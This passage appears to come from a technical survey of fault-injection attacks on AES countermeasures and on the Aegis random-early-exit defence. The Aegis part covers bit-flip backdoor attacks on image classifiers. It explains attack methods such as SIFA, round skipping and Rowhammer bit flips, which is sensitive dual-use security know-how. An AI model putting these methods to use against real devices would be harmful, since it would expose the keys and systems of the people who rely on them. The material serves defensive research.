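In their repair, the chip reduces the difference between the two copies to a single bit after each cipher round. The bit is 0 if the copies agree and 1 if they don't. After each dummy round, the chip does the same with the dummy state and β. If either bit is 1, it replaces the cipher state with the dummy state, rather than trying to spread the error as before. It then releases a random value, whichever round the fault hit. The new scheme also allows several dummy rounds after the last cipher round.

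Patranabis, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2015), in *Fault Tolerant Infective Countermeasure for AES*, gave a formal proof that this design is secure against differential fault analysis. The proof is information-theoretic, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power. Such proofs usually measure how much an observation *Z* reveals about the key *K* by their mutual information, *I(K; Z)*, which is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. According to Baksi and colleagues, in one attack on AES the difference between a correct and a faulty ciphertext carries 32 bits of information about the key. A fresh random value carries no information about the key, even for an attacker who has read the design.

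This kind of argument had been missing in 2012, but it assumes that the attacker can only change data, and cannot skip instructions or change the order in which they run. That is a strong assumption for a smart card, since making a chip skip a check is one of the oldest uses of a glitch.

Patranabis and colleagues knew this and found weaknesses that appear when an attacker can alter the program flow. They added more randomisation to make such attacks less likely to succeed. They also wrote a version of the program that tolerates skipped instructions, and tested their claims in simulation and on a SASEBO-W, a research board for evaluating smart cards.

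### Leaving out a round

In 2016 the two researchers who had broken the original schemes published four attacks on the repaired one. They accepted that the output reveals nothing about the key once infection has taken place, and looked for ways to prevent infection.

The repaired chip follows a random bit string in which a one stands for a useful round and a zero for a dummy round. The string contains 22 ones, and a counter tracks the chip's progress. The scheme checks the data in each round but not the string or the counter. It compares the two copies only after a cipher round, so if a fault makes the chip skip its last cipher round, the final comparison doesn't happen and the chip outputs the state from one round earlier.

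An attacker who also has the correct ciphertext then knows both the input to the last round and its correct output. Without a mixing step, only the key and some public operations separate them, so one such pair reveals the whole key. This attack needs far fewer faults than the one from 2014, which needed eight pairs, provided that the fault has the right effect.

The four attacks cover the most common fault models. In one, the attacker makes the chip skip an instruction, and in another they force a variable to zero. The other two need only a random change to a chosen variable. One of these two stops the encryption near its beginning instead of its end, which also exposes key material. It was the most effective of the four, with a better than 90% chance of a useful result from two attempts against eight dummy rounds. The two researchers tested the attacks only in simulation, with 3,000 runs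 for each setting, and the results agreed with the probabilities they had calculated.

Dummy rounds again help only modestly. The attack that forces a variable to zero works best when the last place in the string holds a cipher round. The probability of this is 22/*t* for a string of *t* rounds, or 73% for 30 rounds and 44% for 50.

One of the four attacks corrupts the random string while the chip is generating it, so that it contains too few ones. The attacker doesn't have to predict or read the string, which exists only because of the defence. Randomising the order of the rounds created new variables that had to be correct to keep the key secret, and the 2015 proof assumed they were.

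Keeping the design secret would have made these attacks harder to target, but would probably have delayed them rather than prevented them. Researchers had been using faults to make ciphers run fewer rounds since at least 2005, so an attacker could try this on an unfamiliar chip without knowing its defence. They could then check whether it had worked by testing the resulting key on a known plaintext and ciphertext.

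The obvious remedy is to protect the string, the counter and the related variables against tampering. The 2015 implementation did this only for skipped instructions, leaving the other fault models open. Designs outside academia can have the same weakness. *SYNFI* (2022) analyses an open-source security chip in which a single fault could change the AES round counter. The researchers added a second counter that counts down while the first counts up. Because the design was public, outsiders could find and correct the problem before the chip was made.

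### A decision that rests on one bit

Opinions of the repaired 2014 scheme continued to differ. Ghosh, Saha and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing fault attacks using fault randomisation with a case study on AES*, observed that no infective countermeasure had lasted, and offered another randomised scheme. Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *Infective Countermeasures Against Fault Analysis*, still called the 2014 scheme, which Mukhopadhyay had helped design, the most secure of its kind in the literature. That claim is defensible for faults in data, but after 2016 it needed a caveat about the round count.

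In 2020, Baksi and colleagues raised the more basic objection that the 2014 scheme is a detection countermeasure. They traced a fault through both the 2012 and 2014 algorithms. In the 2012 scheme, the error spreads through the state and contributes to the output. In the 2014 scheme, the chip instead computes a single bit and, if it is 1, replaces the state with random data. If a second fault flips that bit back to 0, the chip releases the faulty ciphertext, just as it would after an attack on an ordinary comparison.

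The label matters because infective countermeasures are designed to withstand that second fault. A plain comparison is enough against an attacker who can cause only one fault per encryption. The 2014 scheme still has one advantage over a plain comparison, because the chip always outputs something and the attacker gets no error message to learn from.

The line between the two families may not be so sharp. *Countermeasures Against High-Order Fault-Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (2014) contains a proposition that every test-based countermeasure for RSA has a direct infective equivalent, and vice versa. Both kinds check the same arithmetic relation and differ only in what happens when it fails. But this equivalence is logical, while the 2020 criticism concerns how easily an attacker can disable the last step in hardware, so a one-bit decision can still be a weak point even if some infective scheme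 checks the same relation.

Baksi and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally, but Koukoulis's attack with two lasers makes the scenario plausible. An attacker would need to know where and when the chip handles the decisive bit, which would be harder if the layout were unpublished. The random data would not help the defender, because it never reaches the output after a successful second fault.

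Baksi and colleagues repaired the 2012 scheme differently. Their version collects every difference between the copies in the dummy state alone, then runs at least four dummy rounds at the end instead of one. They chose four because after four rounds of AES, no pattern of differences survives with a probability above 2<sup>−113</sup>. The chip adds the dummy state to the result only after these rounds. They consider a separate security proof unnecessary, since the added rounds are those of a cipher that researchers have already studied thoroughly. That is a reasonable argument for how well the error spreads, but it has little bearing on faults in the surrounding program. To protect against skipped instructions, they suggest repeating the critical steps, which does no harm when there is no fault and means that a step repeated three times survives two skips.

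Baksi and colleagues limit their security claim to temporary changes to data. They explicitly exclude bits stuck at one value, identical faults in both copies, and faults that leave the result unchanged. For this last kind, they recommend error correction or masking instead, because the copies agree and an infective scheme has nothing to act on.

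## Does randomised redundancy hold when the attacker uses faults that change nothing?

Detection and infective countermeasures both respond to a difference between two copies of a computation. An ineffective fault, one that leaves the result unchanged, creates no difference, so the chip releases a correct ciphertext. Until 2018 most designers assumed this was harmless, since anyone using the chip receives correct ciphertexts anyway.

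The one known exception came from Clavier, who showed in 2007 that an attacker who can reliably force a value to zero learns that it was already zero whenever the fault changes nothing. Few attackers have that much control over a chip. In 2018, Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues removed this requirement in *SIFA*. Their statistical ineffective fault attack needs only a fault that changes some values more often than others.

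### How correct ciphertexts can give away a key

Suppose a chip handles a secret two-bit value that is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The chip encrypts twice and releases the ciphertext only if the two results match. The attacker uses a fault to force the value's right-hand bit to 0 in one of the encryptions. The last two columns of this invented example show how often each value occurs among the runs that still release a ciphertext.

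| Correct value | Value after the fault | Do the copies agree? | Share of released runs, fault always works | Share of released runs, fault works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | Yes | 50% | 33% |
| 01 | 00 | No | 0% | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 50% | 33% |
| 11 | 10 | No | 0% | 17% |

Every released ciphertext is correct, but the attacker now has a biased sample of them. Even with the unreliable fault, 00 and 10 occur twice as often as the other two values.

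The attacker can't see these values directly, because part of the encryption still lies between them and the ciphertext. In AES, the attacker aims at one byte shortly before the last mixing step and collects the correct ciphertexts. They then guess four bytes of the last round key and calculate, for each ciphertext, what the targeted byte would have been if the guess were right. The right guess reproduces the uneven distribution. A wrong guess jumbles the values, which come out close to even. (Two bits are too few to show this step, because a wrong guess would only swap the four values around.)

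Dobraunig and colleagues rank the guesses by their squared Euclidean imbalance,

*SEI = Σ (p(x) − 1/n)²*

where *p(x)* is the share of runs with the value *x* and *n* is the number of possible values. An even distribution scores 0. In the example, the reliable fault scores 0.25 and the unreliable one about 0.028. The attacker picks the guess with the highest score and doesn't need to know which values the fault favours, or even what it does to the chip.

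The attack fails if the fault changes the value every time, because the chip then releases nothing. It also fails if the fault is equally likely to leave any value unchanged, because the sampled values are then evenly distributed. Dobraunig and colleagues doubt that a defender can count on either condition. For instance, a fault that flips a 1 more often than a 0 makes the distribution uneven.

### Clock glitches on three chips

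The researchers tested the attack on two 8-bit microcontrollers and a 32-bit one, using cheap, imprecise clock glitches. Four of the seven experiments targeted plain duplication with a comparison at the end. The other three targeted the infective scheme that Tupsamudre and colleagues published in 2014, with different numbers of dummy rounds. The figures are for recovering four of the 16 key bytes.

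| Chip and AES implementation | Defence | Faulted encryptions | Correct ciphertexts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATXmega 256A3, software | Duplication | About 1,000 | 220 |
| ATXmega 128D4, software | Duplication | About 1,300 | 5 |
| ATXmega 256A3, built-in AES circuit | Duplication | About 800 | 550 |
| STM32F3 (32-bit), software | Duplication | About 130,000 | 22,000 |
| ATXmega 128D4, software | Infective, 11 dummy rounds | 6,500 | 25 |
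| ATXmega 128D4, software | Infective, 22 dummy rounds | 9,000 | 34 |
| ATXmega 128D4, software | Infective, 66 dummy rounds | 46,000 | 180 |

The equipment performed about 20 faulted encryptions a second, so collecting the data took between one minute and two hours. The number of correct ciphertexts varies so much because the glitches had different effects. On the 128D4, only about 0.4% of the faulted runs in the duplication experiment produced a ciphertext, but that sample was so uneven that five ciphertexts were enough. On the built-in AES circuit, most runs survived, but each one revealed very little.

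Encrypting three or four times instead of twice would not have helped. The attacker disturbs only one copy, and if that copy still comes out right, it matches all the others.

Secrecy would at most have slowed the attack. For the duplication experiments, the researchers found good glitch settings on an unprotected version of the program. They say an attacker without such a version would need much more time but could still succeed.

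The number of failed attempts is a better obstacle. An attacker who gets five ciphertexts from 1,300 attempts sets off the chip's error detection nearly 1,300 times, so a chip that counted errors and shut itself down would stop the attack. Dobraunig and colleagues agree that reliable counting works, but think it is hard to achieve. An unstable power supply can cause errors in normal use, and an attacker who sees from the power consumption that the chip is about to update its counter can cut the power first. Secure counting needs special hardware, which most exposed devices lack.

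### What dummy rounds add to the cost

An infective chip always releases an output, so the attacker has to find out which faults were ineffective. They encrypt the same data again without injecting a fault and keep the first ciphertext if the two match.

The 2014 scheme has two main random elements, the dummy value β and the order of the rounds. β reaches the output only after the chip detects an error, so it does not affect the ciphertexts the attacker keeps. The order of the rounds matters because a glitch may hit a dummy round or the wrong useful round. If the glitch changes nothing there, the attacker keeps a ciphertext that contains no information about the targeted byte. But these samples are spread evenly over all values, so they only dilute the bias.

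The attacker can therefore know the whole design without knowing any of the random draws. The public rule for arranging the rounds is enough to work out where the target round falls most often. With 22 dummy rounds, that is the 41st of 44 rounds, and the attacker aims there every time, as in the attack by Tupsamudre and colleagues.

According to the statistical model of Dobraunig and colleagues, the number of faults needed is proportional to

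*1 / (p · σ² · C)*

Here *p* is the share of faults that change nothing, σ is the chance of hitting the right round, and *C* measures how uneven the sample from that round is (*n* times its SEI). Dummy rounds affect only σ, which in simulations was 44% with 11 dummy rounds, 25% with 22 and 11% with 66. Going from 22 to 66 should therefore require 5.2 times as many ciphertexts, and the measured factor was 5.1. Going from 11 to 22 should have required 3.1 times as many, but the measured factor was only 1.4. The model is unreliable for such small samples, and the researchers suspect that the run with 11 dummy rounds needed unusually many ciphertexts.

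The dummy rounds slowed the attack but did not stop it. With 66 of them, the chip ran 88 rounds per encryption, and the attacker recovered four key bytes after just under 40 minutes of glitching. In a long random order, the chance of a hit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds. The attacker's work then grows with the square of that number, while the chip's work grows linearly. Dummy rounds could therefore protect a device that replaces its key every few thousand encryptions, but they are still much weaker than a random mask.

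Dobraunig and colleagues expected several other defences to fail too, though they didn't test them. The 2015 version of the infective scheme also shuffles the order of the cipher round and its redundant twin. The shuffling makes no difference, because both use the correct key and either is a good target. Fault space transformation, a separate defence by Patranabis and colleagues, encodes the two copies differently, which makes it hard to cause the same error in both. That doesn't help either, because the attacker disturbs only one copy.

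### Why masking was not enough

Masking looks like a natural remedy. The chip splits a secret bit *a* into two random shares with *a = a₀ ⊕ a₁*, and each share by itself is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So a fault that forces *a₀* to 0 leaves it unchanged half the time, whatever *a* is.

But in *Statistical Ineffective Fault Attacks on Masked AES with Fault Countermeasures*, Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues (2018) broke implementations that combined masking with detection, using only one fault per encryption. The attack works because whether an error affects the output can depend on the data being processed. Suppose the chip calculates *a* AND *b* on masked data, and a fault flips *a₀*, which also flips *a*. If *b* is 1, the result changes. If *b* is 0, the result is 0 either way, and the error disappears once the chip no longer needs *a*. The attacker can then infer from a correct ciphertext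 that *b* was 0.

The attacker learns this without knowing any of the shares. The fault doesn't have to be biased, because a perfectly regular bit flip works just as well. Cipher designers can't avoid operations like AND, since a cipher without them would be linear and easy to solve.

### Correcting errors or keeping them visible

One defence is to correct the error, as Breier, Khairallah and colleagues (2019) did with error-correcting codes in *A Countermeasure Against Statistical Ineffective Fault Analysis*. If the chip corrects any single fault, all runs give a correct ciphertext and the attacker no longer gets a biased sample. The simplest version computes everything three times and takes a majority vote, which at least triples the work and protects against only one fault. As Dobraunig and colleagues pointed out in *SIFA*, an attacker can corrupt a second copy with any error. The vote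 then gives the correct result only if the first fault was ineffective, so the attacker gets a biased sample again.

Daemen, Dobraunig and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting against Statistical Ineffective Fault Attacks*, instead made sure that an error can't disappear before the final comparison. They built the cipher from small reversible steps, mainly the Toffoli gate:

*(a, b, c) → (a ⊕ bc, b, c)*

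The gate passes *b* and *c* on unchanged, so anyone can work out the original *a* from the output. Different inputs therefore always give different outputs, and a wrong input can never give the right output. The same is true of any chain of reversible steps. An error in *b* that an ordinary AND would hide still appears in the gate's second output.

Their other condition is that no step may handle all the shares of a secret value. Whether a fault changes a step's result then depends only on random-looking shares. Together, the two conditions make the chance of an error message the same whatever the secret data are, so the surviving runs are no longer a biased sample.

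The proof allows the attacker one fault per encryption, but that fault may alter a step in any way, even a step in the comparison itself. Such a defence needs about twice the resources of masking alone. AES doesn't fit the scheme perfectly, because its substitution step must discard some intermediate values, which the chip must check separately. For ciphers that are hard to rebuild from reversible steps, Daemen and colleagues instead add checks at selected points, and they outline how to extend these checks to several faults. A persistent fault in hardware that the chip reuses counts as a fault in each use, so the single-fault proof doesn't cover it.

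Dhooghe, Ovchinnikov and Toprakhisar (2024), in *StaTI*, relaxed the first condition. A step need not be reversible as long as it turns every inconsistent pair of copies into another inconsistent pair, a property they call stability. For an AND of two duplicated bits, *(a, a′)* and *(b, b′)*, they calculate the two copies of the result as

*z = ab ⊕ (a ⊕ a′)(b′ ⊕ 1) ⊕ (b ⊕ b′)(a′ ⊕ 1)*

*z′ = a′b′*

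Without a fault, *a ⊕ a′* and *b ⊕ b′* are zero and both copies of the output equal *ab*. If *b* is 0 and a fault flips *a*, an ordinary AND would give 0 in both copies and lose the error. Here *(a ⊕ a′)(b′ ⊕ 1)* equals 1, so *z* is 1 while *z′* is 0, and the chip can still detect the error at the end.

Dhooghe and colleagues proved that a masked circuit made of stable steps always gives either the correct result or an error message, provided it meets some further conditions on how it handles the shares. They also proved that the chance of an error message doesn't depend on secret data. Their attacker is weaker than the one in the 2020 proof and can only flip the output of one gate or register, or force it to 0 or 1. In a test with Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 hash standard, the defence roughly doubled the circuit's area without making it slower.

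The proof treats faults and power measurements as separate attacks. *Combined Stability* (Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov, 2025) extends the idea to an attacker who uses both at once. Its design for the AES substitution step still needs only one check at the end of the computation.

### Checking values with a secret tag

Duplicates follow a public rule, so an attacker who can cause two precise faults knows exactly what to change in each copy. Some designers therefore attach a secret tag to every value. For a value *x*, the tag is

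*τ = α · x*

where α is a secret random number and the multiplication takes place in a finite field. An attacker who changes *x* by δ must also change the tag by *α · δ*, which requires knowing α. If α is one byte long, a blind guess succeeds about once in 256 attempts. The method is public, and if the chip draws α anew for each run, the attacker can't carry over anything learned about it from one run to the next.

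An ineffective fault leaves both the value and its tag correct. M&M, a 2019 design that combines masking, tags and infection, does not protect against such faults. *All You Need Is Fault* (Hirata, Miyahara and colleagues, 2023) also presents an attack on one of M&M's AES implementations and proposes a repaired version.

CAPA, published in 2018, checks tags throughout the computation and has a much more ambitious proof. The chip consists of separate areas called tiles, each holding one share of every secret. The attacker may read and alter everything in all but one tile. The designers claimed CAPA was provably secure against faults, measurements and combinations of the two.

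In *CAPABARA*, Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov broke CAPA within this model, using one ineffective fault and one measurement. Before CAPA multiplies two secret numbers, it hides them by adding a random number *a* to the first and another, *b*, to the second. The chip prepares *a* and *b* in advance, together with their product *c*, and checks that *c = ab*. If a fault changes *a* after the chip has calculated *c*, the check succeeds only when *b* is 0. In those runs, adding *b* doesn't hide the second secret number, so the chip exposes it.

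The attacker doesn't have to predict *b*, because the runs that pass the check are exactly those in which *b* is 0. If *b* is one byte, this happens about once in 256 runs. The passing runs are a biased sample of the random numbers meant to protect the secret data, rather than of the data itself as in *SIFA*.

CAPA is based on SPDZ, a protocol that lets several parties compute on shared secrets. SPDZ makes the parties prove that they generated their random numbers correctly, but CAPA omits this check and prepares the numbers in a less demanding way. The attack exploits the missing check. *ABRA-CAPA-DABRA* (Azevedo-Oliveira, 2026) targets the same preparation step and breaks CAPA completely, still within CAPA's own model, by solving a system of linear equations.

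*StaMAC* (2025), by the same three researchers as *StaTI*, combines tags with stability. The tags make it hard to forge a consistent value, and stability carries every inconsistency through to a single check at the end. The paper gives limits on the success of three kinds of attacker: one who faults gates or registers, one who can change registers at will, and one who changes them at random. It does not cover attackers who also measure the chip during the same attack.

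### The zero byte in RS-Mask

RS-Mask, published in 2020, relied on randomness to stop this attack. The substitution step of AES replaces each byte *x* with its inverse in a finite field, then applies a simple linear operation. RS-Mask draws a random *r* and calculates *x⁻¹ ⊕ r* so that the intermediate values look random too. A fault should then hit random data, and its effect should reveal nothing about *x*.

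The difficulty is the zero byte, which has no inverse and AES maps to zero. The formula for other bytes includes a multiplication that gives zero here, so *r* would drop out. The designers therefore added a second calculation for zero and a switch that selects between the two. In *Picking up the Fallen Mask* (2025), Toprakhisar, Nikova and Nikov showed that the switch brings back the dependence on secret data, and they found four places where a single fault is enough.

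| Where the fault occurs | What happens |
|---|---|
| The test for zero | The output is wrong only if *x* is 0 or equals the change that the fault makes |
| The calculation of *r⁻¹*, which only the zero case uses | The output is wrong only if *x* is 0 |
| The part that adds *r* for nonzero bytes | The output is wrong only if *x* is not 0 |
| The point where *r* joins the input byte | The output is wrong, but the infection step uses the same wrong input and notices nothing |

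An attacker who causes a fault in any of the first three places can learn whether a secret byte is zero by comparing the faulted run with a normal one. In the first round of AES, that byte is the XOR of a plaintext byte and a key byte, so a zero means the two are equal. A fault in the last place allows ordinary differential fault analysis.

In all four cases, *r* could be perfectly random and unknown to the attacker. RS-Mask's formal proof showed only that the mapping produces evenly distributed values, and didn't cover faults in the circuit that carries out the mapping. Its designers had tested it against statistical attacks with faults at a single location. The attacker's targets include parts that exist only because of the defence, as with the unprotected round counter in the 2014 scheme.

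Toprakhisar and colleagues proposed a replacement without a switch. It uses an intermediate value *y* that is zero exactly when *x* is, and the fact that

*(y ⊕ yy⁻¹ ⊕ 1)(y⁻¹ ⊕ yy⁻¹ ⊕ 1) = 1*

for every *y*, if the inverse of 0 counts as 0. When *y* is not zero, *yy⁻¹* is 1 and the two factors are simply *y* and *y⁻¹*. When *y* is zero, both factors are 1. The same formula can therefore carry *r* through to the output in either case.

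The researchers simulated faults in every component of the new substitution step, with 500,000 runs for each input value, and found that the chip detected them equally often for all inputs. The circuit takes up 2.85 times the area of a version protected only against power measurements. There is no proof of its security against faults, because existing proof methods assume that a design detects or corrects errors, whereas this one deliberately spreads them. The tests cover many more locations than the single one tested for RS-Mask, but they were done only in simulation and with only one fault per encryption.

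## How does random early exit protect a neural network's weights?

Aegis, a defence that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, adds small classifiers at many points along a neural network. For each input, it picks a few of them at random and answers from one of those, so damage to one part of the network should affect only some of the answers. Aegis uses this method instead of computing everything twice, which does little once an attacker has changed the stored weights, because both runs read the same damaged weight and give the same wrong answer.

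### Answering before the last layer

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, later ones to more complex shapes, and the final layer gives a probability for each category. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) found in *Shallow-Deep Networks* that networks can classify most pictures without using every layer. They attached six internal classifiers to each of four standard networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the way through the computation. Each internal classifier condenses the output of the hidden layer it is attached to and turns it into probabilities for the same categories as the final layer.

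For 95% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, at least one internal classifier was right. The figure was 69% for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories. For some pictures, an internal classifier was right but the final layer was wrong, so the later layers did harm.

When a network is in use, nobody knows which internal answers are right, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Kaya and colleagues used a threshold on each internal classifier's confidence, its highest probability. If an internal classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, the network answers "cat" and skips the remaining layers. On CIFAR-10 and the 100-category CIFAR-100, this halved the average computation, with little or no loss of accuracy in most of the networks.

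The owner can add internal classifiers to a finished network, as Aegis does, by freezing the original weights and training only the classifiers. This training is quick, but the classifiers are weaker than if they had been trained together with the rest of the network.

Kaya and colleagues also found a security benefit. They tested a network with a backdoor that a malicious trainer could have planted. The backdoor made the network label almost any picture with a small white square as a dog, but it took effect only in the late layers. The fourth of the six internal classifiers still recognised 87% of the marked pictures correctly, while the final layer recognised 12%. With early exits, the share of marked pictures labelled as dogs fell from 98% to 17%. However, this attacker had not expected any exits and had not flipped any bits.

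### What fixed exits leave exposed

Wang and colleagues tested their defence against three published targeted bit-flip attacks. TBT installs a backdoor by changing only the final layer. TA-LBF also changes only the final layer, but it uses no trigger and aims to make the network misclassify one particular picture. ProFlip installs a backdoor too, and can change weights in any layer.

Fixed exits, where the network checks every internal classifier in turn, already weaken the first two attacks. A picture that leaves early never reaches the final layer, so the flipped bits there can't affect it. This helps more when more pictures leave early. In one network, VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100, more than 75% of the pictures left from three exits, one of which was the final layer. With 50 flips, TBT still succeeded on 54% of the pictures with a trigger, compared with 66% when the network had no internal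 classifiers.

Popular exits are also predictable, so an attacker who knows the network can find out which exits most pictures use and concentrate the bit flips there.

ProFlip exposes a different weakness. Each layer feeds the next, so a change in a hidden layer carries forward to every later exit. Only images that exit before the damaged layer are certain to be unaffected.

### Drawing the candidates at random

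Aegis adds a random draw to the confidence rule. For each input, the network does the following:

1. It draws *q* candidates from all the exits, counting the final layer as one of them.
2. It runs through its layers and consults only the candidates, in order of depth.
3. It answers from the first candidate whose confidence exceeds the threshold.
4. If no candidate is confident enough, it answers from the last layer among the candidates.

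The layer in step 4 does not have to be the network's final layer. If every doubtful picture went there, the final layer would again become a common exit.

Suppose a network has five internal classifiers, a threshold of 0.90 and *q* = 3. The confidences below are invented and are all for one picture, which the network receives twice.

| Exit | Confidence | First draw: 1, 3, 5 | Second draw: 2, 4, 5 |
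|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | Too unsure | Not drawn |
| 2 | 0.71 | Not drawn | Too unsure |
| 3 | 0.93 | **Answers** | Not drawn |
| 4 | 0.88 | Not drawn | Too unsure |
| 5 | 0.96 | Not reached | **Answers** |
| Final layer | 0.98 | Not drawn | Not drawn |

With fixed exits, this picture would always leave from exit 3. With random candidates, there are 20 ways to draw three exits from six. The answer comes from exit 3 in ten of them, exit 5 in six, the final layer in three and exit 4 in one. An attacker who damages only the classifier at exit 3 therefore affects half the answers for this picture, and one who damages only the final layer affects 15%.

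The random draw doesn't protect against every bit flip. For this picture, exits 1 and 2 never reach the confidence needed to produce an answer, so a change in the shared layers just before exit 3 can affect all 20 draws, whether or not the attacker knows the random numbers.

The choice of *q* is a compromise. If *q* equals the number of exits, the network behaves as it would with fixed exits. If *q* is 1, all exits are equally likely, but the network often has to use the output of a classifier with low confidence. Wang and colleagues used values from 3 to 5, with thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95. They tuned both on training data for each network, without considering any particular attack, so that images left evenly across all exits and accuracy stayed high.

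Small changes to these settings made little difference. In a ResNet32 network on CIFAR-10, varying *q* from 2 to 4 or the threshold from 0.93 to 0.97 changed the success rate of each of the three attacks by no more than two percentage points. But a poor choice, *q* = 8 with a threshold of 0.7, made most images exit at early layers, significantly reduced accuracy, and again gave the attacker heavily used exits to target.

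### Training the exits on a damaged copy

The second component of Aegis deals with damage in the shared layers. The internal classifiers receive the output of those layers, so Wang and colleagues train them to give the right answer even when that output is somewhat wrong.

The defender first copies the network and damages the copy, using a search that runs on ordinary pictures and closely resembles the progressive bit search by Rakin and colleagues. The defender doesn't need to know which attack to expect, only that attackers tend to pick influential bits.

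Every training picture then passes through both networks. If *F<sub>i</sub>(x)* is what layer *i* of the original produces for a picture *x*, and *F̂<sub>i</sub>(x)* is what the same layer of the damaged copy produces, the internal classifier at that layer learns to match both to the correct category:

*F<sub>i</sub>(x) → correct category*

*F̂<sub>i</sub>(x) → correct category*

The undamaged examples keep the classifiers accurate in normal use, and the damaged ones prepare them for an attack. The original weights stay frozen throughout. The method can only prepare the classifiers for damage that resembles the simulated kind. The simulation selects bits that ruin overall accuracy when flipped, whereas a targeted attacker wants to leave most answers intact.

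### What the attacker may know

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can flip exactly the bits they choose and who knows everything about the network and its defence except the random numbers. They also assume that the random numbers are perfect.

Aegis therefore has no stored secret. Its owner could publish everything about it, and Wang and colleagues did release their code, including scripts for attacks that take the defence into account. Only the random draw of exits, made afresh for each input, remains hidden. An attacker has to choose which bits to flip before knowing which exits the network will draw, and because the flips persist, the same ones have to work for one draw after another. To work reliably, they must affect many exits at once, which usually takes more flips.

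This is why Wang and colleagues aim at making an attack harder "rather than totally preventing" it. They accept that an attacker who can change enough bits may still succeed. Their security analysis is qualitative and gives no upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, so the case for Aegis depends on experiments.

Aegis's threat model covers changes to the network's parameters but excludes untargeted attacks, for which other defences existed. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) criticise Aegis and most similar defences for ignoring flips in the program code that runs the network. Qiu and Zhang had both worked on Aegis. The unprotected code presumably includes the part that draws the candidate exits.

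### Results against attackers who ignore the exits

The main experiments tested ResNet32 and VGG16 networks on each of four image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In the first set of tests, the attackers planned their flips as if the network had only its final layer. Each attacker could flip 50 bits, about twice the usual limit at the time. The table gives the average attack success rate over the eight networks, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

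| Attack | Layers it changes | No defence | Fixed exits | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | Final layer | 80% (64–100%) | 38% (9–66%) | 17% (10–36%) |
| TA-LBF | Final layer | 81% (52–100%) | 26% (0.3–71%) | 10% (0.3–20%) |
| ProFlip | Any layer | 88% (77–99%) | 53% (20–75%) | 22% (16–34%) |

Much of the protection against TBT and TA-LBF comes from having exits at all. Fixed exits did slightly better than Aegis in four of the 16 comparisons involving these attacks. The worked example suggests why. With fixed exits, its picture always leaves from exit 3, so damage in the final layer can't affect it, but a random draw occasionally sends it to the final layer. Randomness helps most where many inputs would still leave from the final layer under fixed exits. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, it lowered the success rate of TBT from 54% to 11%.

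Aegis did better than fixed exits against ProFlip in every network. When Wang and colleagues tested the random draw without the training on damaged copies, the attack's average success rate was 29%. The draw therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over fixed exits, and the training for the rest. The benefit of the training ranged from 2 to 13 percentage points.

Defences built for untargeted attacks fared badly in the same tests. Two of them train networks with weights restricted to −1 or +1, which limits how far a flip can move any weight. TA-LBF still succeeded at least 90% of the time against both, and for some networks TBT succeeded more often with these defences than with none.

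When Wang and colleagues raised the flip budget to 500 bits for VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the results depended on where the attack made its changes. TBT and TA-LBF stayed below 13%, because more damage to the final layer helps little when few pictures reach it. ProFlip rose to 58%, whereas against fixed exits it came close to 100% with 200 to 300 flips. Wang and colleagues called 500 flips unrealistic, because flipping a single bit took them tens or even hundreds of seconds. That was a fair judgement in 2023, but later Rowhammer results on graphics processors make it less safe to rely on.

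The Aegis researchers also carried out TBT physically, using Rowhammer on a PC. Ten flips in the final layer of a ResNet32 network for Tiny ImageNet gave the attack a success rate of 77.8% without a defence and 2.0% with Aegis. This confirms that the attack and the defence both work outside a simulation. It is weaker evidence for the random draw, because fixed exits would also have kept some pictures away from the damaged layer, and the researchers report no physical test of them.

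Although their threat model excluded untargeted attacks, Wang and colleagues tested Aegis against one by Rakin and colleagues. Aegis multiplied the number of bit flips needed to reduce a network to guessing by between 2 and 38. The factor of 38 came from a network that needed 7 flips without the defence and 269 with it. In six of the eight networks, the factor was below five.

All these attackers chose which bits to flip without considering the exits. Targeted attackers who did consider them succeeded up to 61% of the time, still using 50 flips, and the untargeted attack by Abumandour and colleagues needed a median of only two extra flips.

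### What the defence costs

Aegis lowered accuracy on normal pictures by 0.28 to 1.96 percentage points, or 1.2 on average. Fixed exits lowered it more in all eight networks. Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same structure and settings, so choosing exits at random doesn't seem to reduce accuracy further, and training on damaged copies may even help.

The additional classifiers take up memory, which matters more for small networks. On CIFAR-10, VGG16 grew from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes, while ResNet32 more than tripled, from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes. (The paper lists both pairs of figures under VGG16, evidently by mistake.) Both networks still fit easily on a cheap device. Training the new classifiers was 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the whole network.

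Unlike the cipher defences, Aegis makes the computation faster. On two small computers, an NVIDIA Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, Aegis took 46% to 59% as long to answer as the original network, because most pictures skip some layers. The original network always runs every layer, so an owner who already uses early exits to save time would gain less.

Wang and colleagues describe the defence as non-intrusive because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Yan and colleagues see it as a redesign of the network, which is hard to apply to a system already in use. Both descriptions are fair, because the owner keeps the original weights but needs training data for the new classifiers and has to replace the program that runs the network.

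### A replication on easier pictures

In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, a coursework project at the University of Toronto, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested the defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are much easier to classify than the pictures in the original tests. They attached internal classifiers to ResNet32 and VGG16 networks already trained on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. They then trained these classifiers on the MNIST digits in three ways: with damaged copies of the network, as in Aegis; with ordinary data; or with digits rotated, shifted, blurred or partly erased.

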